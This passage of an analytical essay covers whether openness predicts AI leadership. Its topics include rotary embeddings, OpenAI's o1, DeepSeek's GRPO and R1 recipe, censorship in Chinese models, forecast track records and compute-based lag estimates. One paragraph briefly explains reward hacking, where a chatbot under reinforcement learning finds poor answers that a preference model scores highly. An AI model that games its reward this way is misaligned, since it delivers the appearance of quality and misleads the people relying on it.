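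The first results were good but not dramatic. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) reports that Su's model translated better than the original transformer. It also learned faster than BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and clearly beat it on three of six datasets. Few readers of those results would have predicted that most of the world's language models would come to use the method.

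Rotary embeddings spread quickly anyway. Su and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in April 2021. By July, *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) had applied the method to speech recognition, and by May 2022 a South Korean group was using it to match points between images in *TransforMatcher* (Kim, Min and Cho, 2022). The journal version appeared only in 2024, the year Meta released Llama 3, which uses the method. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D. Developers could adopt it easily because it needs only a few lines of code and no extra weights.

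Zhuiyi gained very little from publishing rotary embeddings. It did not become a frontier laboratory, and Su later moved to Moonshot. If the company had kept the method to itself, its chatbots might have been slightly better, and China would have had no entry among the 27 borrowed methods in Barnett's list.

### OpenAI's o1 and what it left out

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1, with one attempt per problem, solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved about 10%.

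OpenAI's o1 announcement disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning on a large scale, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not disclose the training problems, the algorithm, the size of the model or how OpenAI scored the model's attempts. OpenAI also hid the reasoning that o1 writes out before it answers and showed users a summary instead. It gave several reasons, including safety monitoring and "competitive advantage". Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers had to pay for text they could not read. Hiding the reasoning also made o1 harder to distil.

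In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For chatbots, the score usually comes from a second model that has learned human preferences. At scale, the chatbot finds poor answers that the second model scores highly. Mathematics and programming tasks can avoid this problem because a simple program can check whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests.

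Much of this was public before DeepSeek released R1. According to Interconnects, reinforcement learning with checkable answers was part of the open training recipes of 2024, such as Ai2's Tülu 3, released that November. Outsiders lacked evidence about how far this method would go with a strong model and a lot of compute, and o1's results gave them a good part of it.

### GRPO and the R1 recipe

DeepSeek also had its own algorithm by then. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in February 2024, seven months before o1. Three of the paper's main contributors were interns from Tsinghua University and Peking University.

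GRPO is a cheaper form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. Both need to know whether an attempt was better than expected, since rewarding every correct answer equally would waste effort on easy questions. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it uses a great deal of memory, and it has a hard job when the only score arrives at the end of a long answer. GRPO drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt's advantage $A_i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

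$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.7$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.6$. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so the developer has to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Two other terms in the formula keep the weights from changing too much at once.

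DeepSeek's paper on the finished model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes an experiment that used no human examples. DeepSeek took the base version of V3 and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its working between two markers, but not for reasoning in any particular way. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. During training, its answers became much longer and it began to check and revise its work.

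R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek fixed this with a few thousand edited examples, a reward for sticking to one language, and a final stage of training on human-style preferences.

| First attempt at each test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
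| Codeforces (programming rating) | 808 | 1,673 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

OpenAI tested the first two models and DeepSeek the other two, so small differences between the pairs mean little. But the comparison between R1-Zero and R1 shows that the extra training stages made the model more usable without changing its mathematical performance much. Training a strong base model with a simple reward had already produced most of that performance.

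GRPO was less essential than its fame suggests. On a small model, DeepSeek found that PPO did much worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. A laboratory without GRPO could probably have reached similar results with more work and more memory.

### How long OpenAI's secret lasted

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's silence about its method probably delayed DeepSeek by no more than that, because R1 needed a strong base model and DeepSeek finished V3 only in December 2024. A published recipe might have saved it some weeks of experiments. Moonshot described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, within days of R1, which also suggests that the method was not hard to rediscover once people knew what general approach to try.

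However, the 130 days leave out the time before the announcement. While OpenAI was developing o1, outsiders did not know how well the approach worked, and this was probably the more valuable secret. OpenAI revealed that secret when it started selling the model. A company that kept such a model for internal use could protect the secret for longer.

DeepSeek may also have had some help from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models, though it denies adding such text on purpose. Those answers could have improved the base model, but they can't have included o1's hidden reasoning, so DeepSeek still had to work out for itself how to train a model to reason at length.

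### What Chinese laboratories published after R1

Publishing GRPO allowed it to spread, but it became popular only after R1 came out 11 months later and drew attention to it. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) charts how often the term "GRPO" appears in research papers and concludes that researchers adopt a technique extremely quickly once a model has shown that it works.

Other Chinese companies soon published their own versions. By June 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cited Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, and DAPO, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua that modifies GRPO. Outside China, the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a version of GRPO in 2025, and Ai2 did the same for Olmo 3. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google knows whether their best models use it. Research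 on GRPO has continued, and *Predictable GRPO* (2026) proposes a mathematical model of how training with it behaves.

By then the leading recipes had changed. Interconnects takes MiMo Flash V2, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, as typical of 2026. Its developers trained many specialist models, then used them as teachers to combine their skills in a final model as it practised on its own answers. Luo Fuli, listed in DeepSeek's R1 paper as a contributor who had left, went on to lead Xiaomi's MiMo work. Know-how evidently moves between Chinese laboratories when people change jobs as well as through papers, much as it does in California.

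Chinese laboratories also became the main suppliers of open models. Lambert lists 18 key open-weight releases since 2023. Two of the eight before R1 were Chinese, as were nine of the ten from R1 onwards, the exception being OpenAI's gpt-oss. The list reflects one expert's judgment, but the shift is large enough that a different list would probably show it too.

Some licences have become stricter as the models have improved. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, but its licence for GLM-5.3, released in August, requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn more than $20 million. Both companies still publish their weights, so outsiders can study how they build their models.

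DeepSeek's main reward for its openness was probably reputation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), Sebastian Raschka said it had won the hearts of people who work on open models by sharing its own. A good reputation helps a company recruit and attract users, but competitors can still use its recipe to compete with it. The most successful Chinese open models of mid-2026 came from Moonshot and Zhipu.

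### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

In all of these cases, disclosure helped a method spread, and the inventor's employer did not keep most of the benefit. But visibility bias almost guarantees this result, because a technique that a closed laboratory has kept hidden for three years could not be on the list. OpenAI's short-lived secret is therefore weak evidence that secrets are generally short-lived.

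Case histories of famous successes also leave out failures. Researchers in both open and closed countries publish thousands of ideas that nobody adopts, and without counting them we can't say which group succeeds more often. Suppose an open country has 2,000 research teams and produces four famous methods, while a censoring one has 500 teams and produces two. The open country has twice as many famous methods but half as many per team.

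Case histories are much better at ruling out strong claims. ResNet and rotary embeddings disprove the claim that a censoring country can't produce foundational methods, but they say little about whether censorship makes such methods rarer. Suppose that without censorship Chinese researchers would on average have produced four methods of this importance between 2015 and 2025. If such inventions arrive independently and the average is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing at least two is

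$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

This gives 91% for an average of four. If censorship had halved the average to two, the chance would still be 59%. A forecaster who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore raise the probability of no effect only from 50% to about 61% ($0.91/(0.91+0.59)$). If censorship had cut the average to 0.1, the chance would be about 0.5%, so it would be reasonable to drop that hypothesis.

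A proper rate would need a sample chosen without regard to which methods later succeeded. An analyst could take every paper from the main machine learning conferences in 2017, record where each came from, and check which ideas later models adopted. A small random sample would not be enough. If one paper in 2,000 leads to a foundational method, the 186 papers in MacroPolo's 2022 survey would contain about 0.09 such papers on average. The analyst would have to go through tens of thousands of papers to find 20, and would still miss whatever closed laboratories never published.

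## Forecasts that relied on openness, checked against events

Unlike case histories, forecasts are made before the outcome is known. Politicians, scholars and engineers have often cited openness, or the lack of it, when predicting who would succeed in AI, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

### Whether censorship would hold China back

The oldest of these predictions is that a state can't both control information and reach the frontier of technology. This is one side of Huntington's king's dilemma. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to censor the internet to trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He expected the controls to fail, but China kept them and built some of the world's largest internet companies behind them. Lind's smart authoritarianism is one explanation of how China did both.

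Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, written after DeepSeek released R1, makes a newer version of this argument. It argues that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. But there have been only three or four industrial revolutions, and when the first began in Britain, only a small minority of men could vote.

The claim that an authoritarian state can't reach the frontier of AI is no longer plausible. According to *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, the US and China each have several organisations competing near the frontier. It's still unclear whether such a state can lead. By July 2026 no Chinese model had taken and held first place on the best-known overall ranking, according to the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead*.

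Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, made a more careful argument, aimed at Americans who feared that regulating AI would let China win. They put the lag in China's language models at "years, not months", having heard from Chinese researchers that it was at least two or three years. They expected China to be slowed by a shortage of advanced chips, a weak economy, demanding regulation, dependence on research published abroad, and censorship. Developers had only crude ways to control what a model would talk about, so avoiding forbidden topics also made it less useful. Companies in China would also be cautious because a mistake could have serious consequences.

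Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate that China lagged by two or three years was reasonable when they made it. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford HAI, puts the American lead in May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks. But a lag that long implied that China would not match the American models of mid-2023 until mid-2025 at the earliest, and DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in December 2024. Toner, Xiao and Ding allowed that Chinese AI might turn a corner, and they were right that it depended on foreign research, as DeepSeek's models did. Their comparison of China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream is a good one, but such a cyclist can stay close to the leaders for a long time.

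Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, took the opposite view a few months later in a South China Morning Post article, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. She argued that censorship mainly affected public chatbots, while most of the economic gains would come from industrial systems such as Huawei's model for coal mines. She thought a shortage of advanced chips and the loss of its best researchers to America would hold China back more than censorship, and that companies with long experience of censoring social media would find ways to censor chatbots.

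Lu was right that censorship would not keep Chinese models from the frontier, but the models that reached it were general models of the kind censors care about, not mining systems. The loss of talent was probably already smaller than she thought, since more than half of the China-educated authors in MacroPolo's 2022 sample seem to have been working in China. Chips may well have mattered more than censorship, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

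### The leaked Google memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, wrote an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that competitors can't copy. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) later identified Sernau as the writer.

Sernau's argument started with LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked in March. Within weeks, outsiders had run it on a laptop and taught it to follow instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustments to a model without changing its original weights, at a cost of about $100 each time. Because people could stack one set of adjustments on another, Sernau expected many cheap improvements to small models to overtake a few expensive training runs. He also expected that customers would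 not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He thought secrecy was pointless because researchers regularly left Google for its competitors.

He was right that know-how would spread quickly, as it did after OpenAI announced o1, but wrong about who would win. Google, which he thought could not catch up with the open models, ranked first in November 2025 on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. Meta, which he called the one clear winner, has not led the field.

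Some of Sernau's evidence was weak even at the time. He reported that Vicuna, a small model made for $300, had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, but GPT-4 had graded the answers, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. The $300 also paid only for adapting LLaMA, not for the large training run that produced it, and larger runs kept producing gains.

The memo's forecast looked more accurate at some times than at others. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average lag on 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days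 behind.

### The argument that China scales but does not originate

A common view in 2026 is that China can scale up other people's ideas but can't produce the next big ones. Probe International's *Innovation under ideological control* summarises two versions of this view. An article for the American Institute for Economic Research attributes China's progress to "borrowed freedom", meaning selective freedom within science and graduates returning from abroad. The AI researcher Cameron Berg, in the *Wall Street Journal*, accepts that authoritarian states can achieve extraordinary technical results but thinks the next breakthroughs will need open inquiry. Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) describes a similar division of labour without the political argument, with American firms making breakthroughs and Chinese firms quickly copying them.

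The argument fits the low Chinese share of the methods that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 borrowed, though ResNet, rotary embeddings and GRPO count against its stronger forms. It also has no deadline, and people can call any Chinese invention incremental until it becomes famous. A fairer version would set the rule now. For example, an analyst could list the methods first published in 2026 and 2027 that laboratories in at least two other countries are using by 2030, then calculate the Chinese share. I'd take a share below 10% as support for the argument and a share above 30% as a refutation.

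| Who and when | Claim | Implied deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 2000 | China can't censor the internet | None | It did | Wrong |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 2018 | Open research will help Chinese AI rise | None | Chinese models were within months of the frontier by January 2025 | Right |
| Sernau, April 2023 | Google and OpenAI can't stay ahead of open models | None, but he thought the gap was closing very fast | Closed models still led in December 2026 | Wrong |
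| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China trails by years, and censorship and other limits will slow it | Mid-2025 at the earliest to match the American models of 2023 | DeepSeek matched a 2024 model in December 2024 | Wrong on the lag |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China is not about to surge ahead | None | No Chinese model has held first place overall | Right |
| Lu, after October 2023 | Censorship won't stop Chinese AI | None | It didn't | Right |
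| Lu, after October 2023 | Chips and talent will constrain China more than censorship | None | Nobody has separated the effects | Undecided |
| Asialink, after R1 | China can't win the AI industrial revolution | None | Too early | Undecided |
| Berg and others, 2026 | The next breakthroughs will need open inquiry | None | Too early | Undecided |

Lee and Sernau both expected publication and open weights to help followers, and followers did get much closer to the leaders. Lee's claim was safer because it didn't depend on the followers winning.

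### What the content rules do to a model

Toner, Xiao and Ding predicted that censorship would make Chinese models less useful, and researchers have since tested part of that prediction. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. It must also use lawful training data, and screen and retrain its models to prevent illegal content. According to Probe International, developers may use a data source only if 95–96% of it is free of politically sensitive material, and the rules on online content now cover 31 categories of risk.

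Still, the final rules are looser than the April 2023 draft that worried Toner, Xiao and Ding. Lu noted that several provisions on training data and accuracy were weakened. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a tolerant approach to generative AI, in which regulators step in once concrete risks appear. Registration hasn't kept many products off the market either. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had completed it by November 2025.

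In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most models each question 100 times in Chinese, and all but one of the models also answered in English.

| Model | Refusals, questions in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% |
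| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–3% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

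Pan and Xu examined whether the rules or Chinese training data caused the refusals. If the data were responsible, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese models also came much closer to American ones on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker engineering was not the main cause. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the rules took effect and refused least of the Chinese models, although its academic origins might explain that. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish that the rules caused the refusals.

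Pan and Xu tested political knowledge, not reasoning, although Probe International cites their study as evidence that censorship directly degrades the quality of reasoning. The smaller gap on less sensitive questions suggests that the damage is mostly limited to sensitive topics. It does affect other topics a little. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. But R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics under the same censorship rules, so any damage to general ability must have been small enough for good engineering to offset.

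Filtering the training data probably costs little too. Suppose the rules forced a developer to discard a tenth of its text. Using the estimate by Mertens and colleagues that ten times the compute adds 0.79 in log-odds, training on 10% fewer tokens would cost

$$0.79 \times \log_{10}\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.04$$

which would lower a score of 50% to about 49%. This assumes that the lost text is no more useful than the rest, which may be false for a model meant to write about history or law. A direct test would train two copies of one open-weight model, one with the political filter and one without, and compare them on mathematics, programming, history and legal analysis. The last two subjects are where I'd expect to find a difference.

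Chinese censorship also affects foreign models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders when users asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. American models therefore absorb some of the bias in Chinese text, even though no Chinese regulator requires it.

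### How forecasting platforms did

On forecasting platforms, many people estimate probabilities for a precise question with a closing date. Most of the relevant questions used Chatbot Arena's ranking. The examples below come from four platforms: the RAND Forecasting Initiative (*In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by*, 2024); Metaculus, which asked whether a Chinese model would outscore every model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Good Judgment Open (*Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, 2024); and the market Polymarket, whose trades appear in Struct's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 in 2025*.

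| Question | Platform | Final probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in the top three within 12 months of October 2024 | RAND | 30% | Yes, after 108 days |
| Chinese model above all Anthropic models, end of March 2025 | Metaculus | 65% | Yes |
| Chinese model above all Google models, same date | Metaculus | 25% | No |
| Chinese model above all OpenAI models, same date | Metaculus | 26% | No |
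| Google ranked first, 14 November 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 93% | Yes |
| Chinese model ranked first by the end of 2025 | Polymarket | 0.1% | No |

RAND's 88 forecasters did badly. Their crowd forecast had a Brier score of $(0.30-1)^2 = 0.49$. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The crowd forecast was still 30% when R1 reached third place, three days after R1's release and about four weeks after DeepSeek-V3 came out.

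The Metaculus crowd of 32 did better, but perhaps not as well as the table suggests. Metaculus shows 65% for the Anthropic question but gave the crowd a score of −28.7, where a 50% forecast earns zero. Under its usual logarithmic formula, that score implies a probability of about 41%, so the crowd may have given the correct answer less than a 50% chance when Metaculus scored it.

The correct forecasts in the last two rows are less impressive because forecasters could update until just before the deadline. The question Good Judgment Open opened in December 2024 didn't list a Chinese organisation as an answer. Good Judgment Open's successor question for November 2026, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), listed one, and in January 2026 the crowd gave it 10%. The crowd gave Anthropic only 13%, although Anthropic topped the ranking two months later, so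 forecasters also had trouble predicting changes of lead among American companies.

These platforms publish probabilities without reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight forecasters gave to censorship or publishing. But the forecasters' clearest mistake was underestimating how fast a Chinese laboratory could follow, which resembles Toner, Xiao and Ding's mistake. Forecasters who doubted that a Chinese model would take first place did well.

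### Why remembered forecasts are a biased sample

The table of famous forecasts can't give a reliable success rate, because people remember predictions that were embarrassing or that someone later found useful in an argument. Suppose that 70 of 100 forecasts based on openness were right, and that writers still quote half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones. A reader would find 15 wrong forecasts and seven right ones, a success rate of 32% instead of 70%. The bias could also favor correct forecasts, since writers like to quote people who anticipated DeepSeek.

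The verdicts aren't independent either. DeepSeek's progress in the winter of 2024–25 decided the verdicts on Lee's forecast, Toner, Xiao and Ding's forecast about the lag, and Lu's forecast about censorship, so the table contains far fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades all 69 forecasts that this annual survey made from 2018 to 2025, which avoids selective memory. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2021 the survey predicted that within a year Anthropic would publish research on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and so become a third major center of AI research. The survey graded that forecast a miss, but Anthropic went on to lead the field while publishing little about how it builds its models.

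Even a complete list of forecasts is useful only if they are graded fairly. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Its page explaining the forecast ruled out "a narrow subtask win", but in 2026 the report counted the forecast as correct because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development ranking. Vague questions are even harder to grade fairly. Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)* depended on output, use and prestige. The moderators considered resolving it at 25%, then 5%, and settled on the market's own probability of 7%, so the traders' forecast was graded against itself.

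A fair test would set its questions and grading rules in advance, choosing the questions by a fixed rule rather than by what is in the news. Forecasters would answer each question with a probability, knowing each laboratory's money, computing power and talent, and then give a second probability after learning how open each laboratory was. If the second probabilities scored better, openness would have added information.

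The test would need a lot of questions. Suppose that openness lets a forecaster move from 50% to 60% on a typical question, and that 60% is correct. The Brier score improves by only 0.01 on average, while luck moves the difference by about 0.1 from one question to the next. For the improvement to be twice its standard error, the test would need

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.098}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 380$$

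independent questions. If openness justified a move from 50% to 80%, about 30 would be enough. Questions about the few frontier laboratories overlap heavily, so forecasters could probably collect 30 independent ones within a few years, but not 380.

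## Using openness in a forecast of who reaches transformative AI first

Until someone collects enough questions to test whether openness predicts breakthroughs, forecasters have to weigh it by judgement. Open and closed laboratories also differ in money, chips and staff, so a forecaster who starts with openness and then adds those factors counts the same advantage twice. It is safer to define the question first, then estimate from compute and current position, adjust for talent, and consider openness last.

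### Fixing the question

A forecast of which company will be first can look very different from a forecast of which country will be. If five American companies each have a 15% chance of being first and five Chinese companies each have a 5% chance, the United States has a 75% chance even though no company has more than 15%. Whether the forecast is about companies or countries also affects which kinds of openness matter, because censorship and immigration rules apply to whole countries, while companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

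It is hard to judge when transformative AI has arrived, because its economic effects could take years to appear in statistics. An earlier milestone is easier to judge. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic said in its November share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. A forecasting question therefore has to specify both the milestone and who decides whether it has been met.

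OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). By its own measurements, it had already met an earlier goal of building a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. If a forecasting question depends on such announcements, its answer depends partly on when companies choose to make them.

The question must also cover models that the public cannot use. A workable version might be "According to METR's best estimate published by the end of 2030, which company's AI research will first run at four times its 2024 pace, mainly because AI systems do the work?" This wording counts private progress, as long as METR sees it.

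### Starting from compute and current position

Mertens and colleagues probably overstated compute's share of frontier progress, but compute is still the best place to start. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which has reasons to believe this because it spends so much on chips, but the claim also fits Barnett's finding that many methods took a great deal of computation to develop.

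Companies disclose little about their compute, so forecasters have to use indirect evidence.

| Company | Evidence about its compute |
|---|---|
| Google | Its Ironwood chips should let it serve larger flagship models than OpenAI can in 2026 and 2027, in Nesov's forecast |
| Anthropic | It has access to the same chips, and its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year |
| OpenAI | Its compute has grown significantly since 2025, and its revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year |
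| DeepSeek | It trained V3 with about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 3 to 30 times less than Barnett's range for frontier models in 2025 |

The chip forecast comes from Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, who expects OpenAI to catch up on this measure in about 2028 or 2029. The revenue figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Companies use revenue to buy chips, though they may also spend it on other things or borrow to buy more chips. The comparison for DeepSeek is a little unfair, because it finished V3 in December 2024.

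The same evidence gives only a rough comparison of countries. The three American companies appear to have much more compute than DeepSeek, but one Chinese model from 2024 is a poor guide to what China has now. National totals would also be a poor measure, because being first depends on how much compute one laboratory can use, and the totals include chips that serve customers or sit in many small clusters.

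A company's current position is easier to measure, but it changes quickly. From March 2025 to March 2026, nine models in turn held the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, seven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Artificial Analysis's index. Forecasters should therefore record how fast each company is improving as well as its rank.

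Differences in compute can be converted into months. Cotra treats a model's effective compute as its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor $g$ each year, a follower with $1/R$ of the leader's effective compute trails by

$$12 \times \frac{\log R}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, roughly estimate the gains from better methods. They trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and newer data made it 12 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Assuming the largest training runs also grow about fivefold a year, effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. A follower with a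 third of the leader's effective compute would then be about 5.7 months behind.

If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of $(5/3)^2 \approx 2.8$ in two years. By the same formula, that adds about five months to the lag, more than most adjustments for openness could justify.

### Adjusting for talent and then for openness

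The talent adjustment should be small unless a particular group of researchers has moved. If several senior researchers leave the leader for a rival with enough chips, that might justify taking a month or two off the rival's lag. National talent totals change too slowly to matter within three years. The adjustment also shouldn't count researchers whose work already shows in a company's current models.

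The same applies to openness. If a Chinese laboratory is four months behind, that gap already includes the effects of censorship, and adding more for censorship would count it twice. Only the effect on future progress remains to be counted. If censorship made a laboratory's progress 5% slower than the forecaster had assumed, it would lose about 1.2 months over two years ($0.05 \times 24$).

The table gives a suggested adjustment for each kind of openness, assuming the forecaster already knows compute, position and talent. "Small" means about one month of lag. These sizes are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, because nobody has measured them for frontier laboratories.

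| Kind of openness | Suggested adjustment |
|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes its methods | None. If it suddenly becomes more secretive, raise its chance a little, because its managers may think they have something valuable |
| Other laboratories publish their methods | Small gain for followers, which disappears if the leaders stop publishing |
| The laboratory releases its weights | Small loss, because it gives up income that could buy chips |
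| Its country has information freedom | None within about three years, and a small gain after that |
| Its country attracts researchers | None within about three years, and a small gain after that |
| The state directs its research | Small gain if the remaining work is mostly scaling known methods, small loss if it needs a new idea |

The second row matters more than the first for forecasting a race. DeepSeek built V3 mostly from other people's published methods, so someone forecasting DeepSeek's chances should watch Google's publications more closely than DeepSeek's.

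Open-weight releases are also only partly open. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Patel and Han found that data improvements contributed about three times as much as model improvements, so a release without its data recipe may leave out the more valuable part.

### What open weights add to a ranking

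In Mozilla's ranking from 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open-weight models held the next four. A forecaster can turn this into an odds ratio, which compares closed models' odds of being in the top four with open models' odds. Because no open model was in the top four, the simple ratio is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half to every count:

$$\frac{4.5/0.5}{0.5/4.5} = \frac{9}{0.11} = 81$$

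The ratio for the whole top ten is between 16 and 117, depending on whether the ninth and tenth models are open. A model picked at random from the top ten has a 40% chance of being in the top four. A forecaster using these counts would lower that to between 7% and 10% after learning that the model's weights are open.

The signal is weaker than it looks. Moving the cut-off from fourth place to fifth adds one open model to the leading group and reduces the ratio among the top eight from 81 to 21. The gap between the two groups was also small. According to Mozilla, the best open model on that date was five points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. The average gap of eight points equals about four months, so five points is about two and a half months.

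Openness is an even weaker predictor once compute is known, because most closed models in this invented set of 200 had large training runs and most open ones had smaller ones.

| Invented models | Closed, in the top group | Open, in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 48 of 80 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Smaller training run | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

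The odds ratio is about 4.6 across all the models, but only about 1.2 among models with similar compute. So a forecaster who knows the size of a model's training run should barely change the estimate after learning whether its weights are open.

The real figures are at least consistent with this pattern. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a 2.3-fold difference in effective compute ($10^{4.4/12}$). DeepSeek's V3 used at most a third of the training compute of Barnett's frontier models, so compute alone could explain a lag of that size. DeepSeek may even have done better than its compute would suggest, perhaps because it could learn from the leaders.

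Amazon is a possible counterexample because it is one of the world's richest companies, yet its open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind at release. But Amazon was selling a cheap model, and nothing suggests that it used as much compute as Anthropic or OpenAI.

Companies rarely disclose their compute, so open weights are still somewhat useful as a proxy for it. If an unfamiliar start-up releases its weights, that is mild evidence that it has fewer resources than the leaders. A release by Google adds almost nothing, because its resources are already well known.

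### How often a follower arrives first

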